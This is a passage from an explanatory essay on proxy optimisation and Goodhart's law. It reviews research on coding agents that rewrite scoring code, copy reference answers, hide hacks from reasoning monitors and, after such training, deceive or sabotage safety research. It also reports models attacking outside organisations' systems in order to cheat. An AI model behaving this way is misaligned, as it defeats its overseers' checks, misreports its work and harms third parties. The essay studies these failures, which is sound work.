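|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 99% | 1.4% |

Real training is less tidy, but experiments show a similar pattern. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained open models on programming problems with known loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes more consistently after the researchers switched to problems that a strong commercial model solved only about 5 per cent of the time.

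### How often coding agents cheat

The independent evaluator METR tests how well AI agents write software and do AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that altered the scoring code, copied the reference answer used to check their work, or exploited other gaps in the set-up. An early version of OpenAI's model o3 did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on a large set of tasks called HCAST. On a smaller set, RE-Bench, this was more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30 per cent of runs, and on one RE-Bench task it happened in every run. The RE-Bench tasks were harder and let the model see the whole scoring function.

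METR found these cases by examining unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. People reviewed what either method flagged. In a trial on runs by an older model, the two methods together found five hacks, but the first missed two of them and the second missed one. The published rates may therefore be too low.

o3 could describe what users wanted, whereas the boat had no information about what a race is for. After o3 proposed one hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also varied the instructions on one task, running each wording 20 times. The model planned a hack in 16 runs with the original wording, 16 when told not to cheat, 19 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 14 when told that the code would help research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, these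 differences could be due to chance. A small independent test, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found hacks in 10 of 10 runs but only 3 of 10 with an instruction more specific to the situation, so wording can matter.

People who attempted METR's tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who used an exploit comparable to the AI agents'. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

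Developers now test for reward hacking before release. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists it among the risks examined. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on coding problems that a model can pass only by hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews other recent results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers tests in which agents had to find hidden strings by breaking into simulated systems, within set rules.

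| Model | Conditions | Cheating found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of the MirrorCode tasks | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to hack | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to hack | *Reward Hacking* |
| GPT-5.4 | Simulated hacking tasks with rules | 14.1% | The Decoder |
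| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs | 63% of successful solutions retrieved, not worked out | Rogero |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the models. Agents given an impossible problem cannot pass honestly, so they probably cheat more often than they would in everyday work. The 63 per cent is a share of successes and depends on another model's judgement about where each solution came from.

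There is also no clear trend with capability. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. Instructions not to hack also have uneven effects. *Reward Hacking* reports hacking rates on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. The instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24.0 per cent).

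### Whether the habit spreads

Learning to cheat on coding tests would be more serious if it also made an agent deceptive in other settings. Anthropic tested this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave models information about certain exploits, either in the instructions or through further training on invented articles that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme where the exploits worked. Afterwards, they tested the models for unrelated misbehaviour.

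Rogero reports that models that learned the exploits became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but left it in more complex tasks.

The researchers could prevent much of the spread through "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model may still learn to exploit the task, but it is then following instructions, so training no longer rewards disobedience. Anthropic recommends the method as one defence among several. Rogero notes that later work has found gaps in it and that researchers do not fully understand why it works.

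Attempts to repeat the result on other models have found weaker effects. Golechha and colleagues ran the same six tests of misbehaviour, with some corrections, on four models whose weights are public. All four learned to hack when the instructions described the exploits, but misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent. In the worst run that relied on invented articles alone, the average rate of misbehaviour across the six tests was 12.8 per cent. Most of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time, while the other five averaged about 2.4 per cent.

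In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov let two models discover exploits on their own in a more varied set of coding tasks. Both models came to hack frequently, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but their scores on the six tests stayed near zero. Yudelson and Ivanov also reversed inoculation by telling one of the models during training that hacking was completely unacceptable. It soon resumed hacking but still did not misbehave elsewhere. Rewarding a model for breaking an explicit rule therefore does not always make its misbehaviour spread.

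Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the invented articles taught Anthropic's models to see reward hacking as a single trait belonging to a malicious character. Golechha and colleagues' results give this some support, since the articles alone increased misbehaviour in two of their four models, before any reinforcement learning. But one of their models framed a colleague in 27 per cent of cases after training without the articles, so the articles cannot be the whole explanation. The models and training methods also differed between the studies.

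The evidence that one kind of hacking leads to others is more consistent. Yudelson and Ivanov's models tried exploits on unfamiliar coding tasks much more often than before. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to carry over.

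### Punishing what a monitor can see

METR warns that using a second model to watch for hacks and penalising them during training also rewards any hack the monitor misses. It would rather developers use the monitor's findings to repair the checker. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

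A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises it. When Golechha and colleagues added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, some models still learned to hack but wrote reasoning that described solving the problem honestly. UK AISI, where they work, found in its own tests that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

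### An agreed goal and a costly check

In reward hacking, as in the failures of feeds and medical scores, the proxy works until a system searches hard for ways to raise it. People who score well at CoastRunners have usually finished the race, and people who read more pages of a book chosen by a librarian are usually glad of the book. Feedback loops occur here too. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. As Rogero recounts, the company then trained newer models on those answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

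The main difference is that people seldom disagree about the goal, whereas they can argue about what makes a welfare check fair or a news feed good. Everyone involved wants the boat to finish and the program to work, and they can check afterwards by watching the race or running the program on new data. The developer usually wants to fix the problem too, because customers will not pay for code that only appears to work, while a social network can profit from engagement that its users regret. Hacking has persisted at several companies despite this incentive, which METR takes as a sign that it may be hard to eliminate.

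In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

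Cheating can also harm third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and of several other organisations. The models were apparently looking for a way to cheat on their tests. Rogero reports that models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, and that nobody noticed until it crashed. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to exploit the same system, and the attacks on outside organisations followed shortly afterwards.

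## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap between proxy and value

A system that searches harder finds more options that score well on the proxy, including more that do so without serving the human value it stands for. Theorists have tried to work out when this merely wastes effort and when it leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

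- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in conditions unlike those in which people observed the proxy to work. An instrument may understate the wind once it blows harder than the instrument was designed for.
- *Causal*: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anyone anything.
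- *Adversarial*: someone else exploits the proxy for their own ends. Manheim gives the example of the energy company Enron, which manipulated electricity prices in a market that set them by known criteria.

The mechanisms often occur together. Version 2 of the library's recommender was an extremal failure, because it recommended far more serials than the librarians ever had. When publishers wrote divisive posts to suit Facebook's formula, they added an adversarial failure to any errors already in the formula. Label bias is different because it distorts a proxy before anyone optimises it.

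Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error. How much harm the effect does depends on how often very large errors occur.

### Selecting for errors

Let *V* be the true value of an option, *X* the error in measuring it, and *U* its score on the proxy:

U = V + X

Suppose *V* and *X* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Swapping *V* and *X* would then change nothing, so on average each contributes half of any score *u*:

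E[V | U = u] = u/2

An option that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. The proxy exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better option.

The error can instead have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. In the table, *V* is still normal, but *X* follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to 1/(3 + x²)². Most errors are still small.

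| Score on the proxy | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an option that scores 20 is worth less on average than one that scores 2. An error of 20 or more occurs about once in 7,000 options, whereas a true value of 10 or more occurs about once in 10²³, so a score of 20 almost always comes from a large error. If a system picks the highest-scoring option from a million, that option's expected value is about 3.4 with normal errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it typically scores over 100 but has an expected value below 0.05.

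Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results when the value *V* and the error *X* are independent. If *X* has a heavy tail and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, the expected *V* of options scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the tail of *X* is lighter than any exponential curve and *V* has no upper limit, the expected *V* of those options grows without limit.

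When a proxy's error is independent of true value, extreme selection can fail to raise expected value at all, but it cannot push it below the average. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier account of the same work, a reader objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up where one started. The result can be much worse if the largest errors belong to the worst options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet harder selection drives expected value towards minus infinity.

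Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* also doubted that errors are ever independent of value, since a proxy usually works well in familiar conditions and badly elsewhere. A counterexample in the discussion shows that making a proxy more accurate for the best options can make it worse to optimise. In it, *V* is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when *V* lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy measures the best and worst options perfectly, but very high scores come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, so expected value levels off at 1 (not 0, as the discussion states) instead of growing.

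A proxy that correlated strongly with the goal in past data can still mislead under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for cases where the errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation is 0.9, narrowing the selection beyond the top 49 per cent of options may be counterproductive. By the same limit, safely selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

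In one simulation, a recommender's suggestions gradually shift what a user wants. The designers' test underestimated this influence, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest test score, 61,099, produced true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available algorithm would have produced 56,539. The simulation is too simple to show how common such failures are, but it shows how a test based on fixed assumptions can miss the effects of deployment that performative prediction describes.

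### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail even when it is measured without error. A hospital may count every appointment correctly and still neglect patients at home. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that measure some of the things people value and omit others.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Because resources are limited, a combination of attributes is possible only if a cost function, which rises with every attribute, stays below a fixed limit. The proxy rises with each of the *J* attributes it includes (*J* < *L*) and ignores the rest. The system keeps raising the proxy until it reaches the highest possible score, or indefinitely if there is none.

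If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This alone isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

A second theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes welfare below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This second condition typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or becomes increasingly hard to raise.

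In an invented example of this pattern, a program divides 100 hours of nursing time a week between clinic appointments, which the hospital counts, and home visits, which it does not. Both have diminishing returns, with *h* hours of either producing a benefit of √h. If *a* is the benefit from appointments and *b* the benefit from home visits, the limit on hours is a² + b² ≤ 100. Patients' total benefit is a + b, but the program maximises only *a*.

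| Hours on appointments | Benefit from appointments (proxy) | Benefit from home visits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 96 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The total peaks at 14.1, when the hours are evenly split. After that, each gain on the proxy brings a larger loss for patients. Moving the last four hours adds 0.2 to the proxy but takes 2.0 from home visits. The loss is limited here because home visits cannot fall below zero, but trust in a hospital can turn into hostility. The theorem covers such cases if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

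Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed that can serve advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value eventually falls below its starting level if the designers include only two of these four in the proxy, whichever two they choose.

Another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that every improvement makes something else worse, while real changes sometimes benefit everyone. The objection limits how early the theorem applies, since a system can start with idle resources that it can use without harming anyone. For example, version 1 of the library's recommender improved both page turns and satisfaction by removing unsuitable books. But a system that keeps optimising will use up such opportunities, and after that the proxy can rise only if something else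 gets worse.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether designers could choose a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. They consider a set of *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. Let *J₁(π)* be the expected reward of policy *π* under the true reward function, and *J₂(π)* its expected reward under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if the set contains two policies *π* and *π′* such that

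J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from *π′* to *π* improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any gain on the proxy is then at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off.

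The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 point against 0.9), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.9 points against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Policies with equal true reward therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these frequencies, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of surfaces are not parallel, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. When every small change is available, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same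 reward. Restricting the system to policies that already score well does not help, because it can still make small changes among those policies.

With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result to require that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward function that distinguishes between the policies must rank them in one order or its reverse, so such a proxy cannot simply be less detailed than the true reward.

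The definition is so strict that a pair is hackable even if no training process would find the only conflicting policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue doing so. They stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

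### How reward models fail under pressure

Developers can measure the effect of optimisation in chatbot training because they can control how far a model moves from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgements, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised chatbots against these smaller proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

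They measured the distance between the optimised policy *π* and the original *π₀* using the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each output *y*:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical. With *d* as its square root, the true reward *R*, relative to the start, approximately followed one of two curves:

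R(d) = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of *n* answers

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, *α* determines the size of the early gains, and *β* determines how quickly they reverse. When a system picks the best of *n* answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, picking the best of about 6 answers gives a true reward of 0.75. Picking from about 150 gives the maximum of 1, and picking from about 22,000 lowers it to 0.75 again.

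Gao and colleagues got their curves from models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. Coding agents have since learned to alter the code that scores them. Meta's version 12 showed a similar pattern with real users, who engaged less when its replies got unusually high scores from the reward model.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is based on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that it fails if rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose an answer with a reward of 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion under the original model. A new model that gives such an answer once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.02, compared with about 1 for picking the best of six answers. The penalty is therefore very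 small, although the extra reward may be entirely error.

When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. In one test, they searched for answers that would fool a model, but the answers they found earned too little reward and were too improbable for a chatbot to exploit. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured, though the two teams studied different models. More likely, a reward model's errors depend on the kind of answer, so training moves the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores too highly.

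According to the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Laidlaw and colleagues later proved that a different penalty, based on *chi-squared divergence*, does limit the gap between proxy and true reward. It penalises making a very rare answer common much more heavily, but it also discourages good answers that the original model would almost never have given.

### Objectives that judge only outcomes

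*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable system to make its objective safe. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes, such as a cured disease, regardless of how the system achieved them. The system can therefore find methods that nobody knows how to specify, but it can also use harmful ones.

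Marklund and colleagues use as their baseline a system that knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, would fall over and lie there. A highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary goal could do much worse, because it would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold *v*, set between the baseline and this worse result.

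Let *I* be the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. To stay above the threshold on average, a system that fully optimises the proxy needs

I ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here *b* is the average true reward from optimising the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation, and *p* is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small *p* raises the requirement because the safest outcome may be impossible, so the designer has to list many alternatives.

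With the invented values *v* = 0.5, *b* = 0.01 and *p* = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Any developer could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The alarming conclusion depends on those estimates as much as on the theorem.

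It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second theorem assumes that the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic generalisation to later work, although reward models depend on generalising from a limited number of human judgements.

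Their practical example is an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator to pass the tests. A designer could rule out this strategy but would have to anticipate all the others.

### When a proxy stays useful

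Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider a system that chooses a mixture of policies *P* to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where *P₀* is a harmless starting mixture and *λ* is the optimisation pressure. Even if the designer can convey only a tiny amount of information, there is some proxy and some positive *λ* for which the system does better than the starting point, as long as some of the starting policies are better than others. The theorem does not tell a designer where to stop.

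Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy can also guide small steps if it includes whatever people currently need most and the system wastes no resources. When the nurses in the example spend only four hours on appointments, moving one more hour from home visits to appointments adds about five times as much benefit as it removes. The count of appointments is then a good guide until the hours are split evenly, at which point the hospital should start counting home visits instead. But to know when to switch, the hospital needs at least a rough idea of the benefit of home visits, which it has not been measuring.

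Some proxies may remain useful even when fully optimised. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) represents the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle. Effort devoted entirely to the proxy advances the goal in proportion to the cosine of that angle. At 60 degrees, this effort still achieves half as much as effort aimed directly at the goal, and it does harm only beyond 90 degrees. But the angle is fixed, so the model cannot represent a proxy like the library's page count, which was a useful guide at first and later a misleading one.

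A system that ranks options differently from its user can be more helpful than one that ranks them the same way. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025), a driver, Alice, chooses between three routes, of which only the first has any value to her. One time in ten she mistakes the second route for the first, but she never confuses either with the third. If a map program ranks the routes as she does and offers her the best two, she chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. If it wrongly ranks the third route above the second and offers her the first and third, she always chooses correctly.

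The program helps Alice because its mistakes differ from hers and it still offers the route she needs. She also makes the final choice, and nobody trains the program on the routes she picks. If the program left out the first route, her good judgement could not help her.

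## What the failures have in common, and disputes over their cause

The documented cases come from hospitals, welfare offices, social networks, markets and software testing. The table compares how each organisation came to use its proxy, who was harmed and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Value | Proxy | Why the proxy | Who lost | How the problem came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
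| Health-cost score | Care for the sickest | Total spending | Already in insurance claims | Black patients | Researchers with medical records | A better label worked in tests; current use unclear |
| Liver allocation | Years of life gained | Survival over five years | No longer-term data | Younger adults, to a disputed extent | Patient groups and outside researchers | Revisions and a review; time horizon apparently unchanged |
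| Predictive policing | Less crime | Recorded crime | Already in police files | Black and low-income residents, in simulations | Researchers with a health survey | Governments are expanding it |
| Rotterdam fraud model | Correct benefits | Past findings of fraud | Already in city files | Young people, women, poor Dutch speakers | City evaluation, then journalists | Suspended in 2021 |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Correct benefits | Past findings of a problem | Already in city files | Women and Dutch applicants, in the pilot | The city's own tests | Stopped in 2023 |
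| Amazon's hiring tool | Good hires | Patterns in past CVs | Ten years of CVs on file | Possibly female applicants | Amazon's own staff | Team disbanded |
| YouTube | Satisfied viewers | Clicks, then watch time | Logged for every video | Viewers | YouTube's own staff | New objectives and surveys |
| Facebook | Meaningful contact | Weighted comments, shares and reactions | Logged for every post | Users and the public | Staff research, later leaked | Lower weights for some signals |
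| X | Posts that users value | Predicted engagement | Logged for every post | Readers of political posts | Researchers' surveys | X reportedly changed how replies count |
| GPT-4o update | Helpful, honest answers | User ratings, among other signals | A button under each answer | Users | Public use, after some testers' unease | Withdrawn within days |
| Job and housing adverts | Equal opportunity | Cheap clicks | Already used in the auction | People who never saw the adverts | Researchers who bought adverts | Legal settlement on housing adverts |
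| Pricing software | Competitive prices | Seller's profit | It is the owner's goal | Shoppers | Economists' simulations and petrol prices | Some rules on shared software |
| Coding agents | Working programs | Passing tests | Quick and automatic | Developers, customers, hacked organisations | Evaluators who read transcripts | Repairs, but cheating continues |

### Shared features and exceptions

Most of these proxies were cheap because someone was already recording them. Chatbot training is a partial exception, since developers pay people to compare answers, although they get users' thumbs-up ratings for free.

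Most of the proxies also tracked the value they stood for in ordinary conditions. Sicker patients do cost more on average, and a program that passes its tests usually works. *Building less-flawed metrics* credits measurement with real improvements in medicine, education and business, and attributes later failures both to that success and to unthinking overuse. Amazon's tool is an exception, because its ratings were close to random. The health-cost score fits only partly, because spending was a good guide to need overall but understated Black patients' needs before anyone optimised it.

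Many of the organisations judged success by the number they were optimising. Actuaries compared health scores by how well the scores predicted cost, and OpenAI launched its update partly because users rated it well. Amsterdam did better by testing Smart Check for bias, running a pilot and stopping when the results were poor.

The people harmed usually had little say in how the systems were designed or used. Shoppers do not choose a seller's software, and a woman who never sees a job advert cannot complain about it. Amsterdam did consult benefit recipients, but continued against their advice. Coding agents are the clearest exception, because a developer who ends up with a broken program often chose the test that the agent cheated on.

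Finding the failures generally required people or data from outside the optimising team, such as medical records, a drug-use survey or files that a city disclosed by accident. Amazon, YouTube and Facebook found problems themselves, but Facebook's researchers needed user surveys and a close look at the content because the interaction count showed an improvement.

### A mistake in the objective

Some researchers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argue that these failures occur because designers gave the system the wrong objective, and that designers can correct it. Hadfield-Menell's work with Zhuang suggests that designers keep updating the proxy as people's most pressing needs change.

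The health-cost score supports this account better than any other case. Changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm. YouTube also reduced misleading thumbnails by optimising for watch time instead of clicks. Coding agents fit the account too, since passing a test was never the real goal, but their case gives less hope that correcting the measure will solve the problem. Within days of OpenAI's repairs to one system, its models had found another way to exploit it.

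Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, doubt that any single number could be the right objective for a system that affects many people. They accept that one number may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but people disagree about values. Even if everyone agreed to rule out waste, many outcomes would remain in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Fairness is the question of which of those outcomes to choose, and efficiency cannot answer it.

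They also cite a result that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, about estimating three or more unrelated quantities from noisy measurements with the lowest total squared error. The best-known method estimates each quantity from its own data. James and Stein found a method that makes each estimate depend on all the data and has a lower expected total error, whatever the true quantities are. Kloumann and Tygert consider this bizarre, because data about one quantity contain no information about the others. Someone who cares only about the total should use James and Stein's method, but it can make the estimate of one quantity worse while improving the total, which matters if each quantity is a different person's medical need.

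They would rather imitate the legal system by setting prohibitions and reacting quickly when something goes wrong. That would work better for harms people can recognise, such as an agent tampering with its tests, than for the health-cost score, which broke no obvious rule.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, identify six problems in the use of optimisation, and a wrong objective is only part of the list:

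- *Misspecified values*: A shirt company that minimises the cost of cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The liver score similarly omits quality of life.
- *Problematic decision boundaries*: A transport authority may fix its car-pool lanes first and its tolls afterwards, although each affects the other. The same mistake over time creates feedback loops, for which Laufer and colleagues use PredPol as their example.
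- *Neglect of other people's goals*: A company board without union members may pay its earnings to investors, while a board with them might raise wages. Pricing software neglects shoppers in this way.
- *Mislabelling and mismeasurement*: The health-cost score is their example of a biased label. For imprecise measurement, they describe a method of choosing investments that put too much money into the assets with the largest estimation errors. In practice it did worse than dividing the money equally.
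- *Faulty solution steps*: Engineers often solve an easier version of a problem or accept an approximate answer, and may call the result optimal without stating how far off it could be. No case in the table clearly depends on this. The closest is the simulated sellers, which stopped experimenting before they found their most profitable strategies.
- *Using "optimal" as a justification*: Any decision is optimal for some objective. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" is enough to make the worst option the best one.

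A better objective could solve the first and fourth problems. It would not stop a feedback loop or settle whose goals should count.

### An objective that served its owner

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks the search for a better objective misses the main conflict. Lit Hub's *The story of humans versus machines*, an extract from his book *The Means of Prediction*, argues that the conflict is between members of society, not between people and machines. On this view, the system may have done exactly what its owner wanted. Kasy's research brief, Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), concludes that people affected by algorithmic decisions need a say in them.

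Reviewing the book, the economist Autor (2026) quotes Kasy's argument that objectives chosen for profit will serve society only if profit and social welfare coincide. Reformers therefore need leverage over the profits of whoever controls AI. Autor thinks these proposals follow naturally from the analysis but will make many readers uncomfortable.

The two accounts predict different behaviour once an organisation learns about the harm. It should want to correct the system if the harm was a mistake, but resist if it benefits. The health-cost score and OpenAI's update both look like mistakes, because the score's maker helped to test a better label and OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. But Facebook limited one promising fix and weakened another to protect its engagement figures. A seller also has no reason to correct software that keeps prices high.

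Profit cannot explain every case. Amsterdam and NHS Blood and Transplant are public bodies, and both were trying to help the people affected. Kasy's concern about control still applies to Amsterdam, because the benefit recipients on its council could advise the city but not stop it.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives an institutional explanation that depends less on profit. Narayanan argues that some algorithmic harms persist because the surrounding institution is broken, and others because people have no practical way to appeal, while a third group involves political disagreements that research cannot resolve. In 2016, for example, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, and White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen areas. Narayanan considers this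 unjust, but thinks the public has to decide how much a retailer must do to make up for centuries of discrimination.

Narayanan finds only a few cases in which treating the problem as a biased algorithm led to an adequate fix. They include Meta's changes to advert delivery, Amazon's decision to drop its hiring tool, and a British police force's changes to a risk score that flagged too many people from poorer areas. He argues that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. Amazon's case fits this claim poorly, because the company had disbanded the team behind the tool before Dastin's article revealed it to the public in 2018.

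### Predicting what will happen to a person

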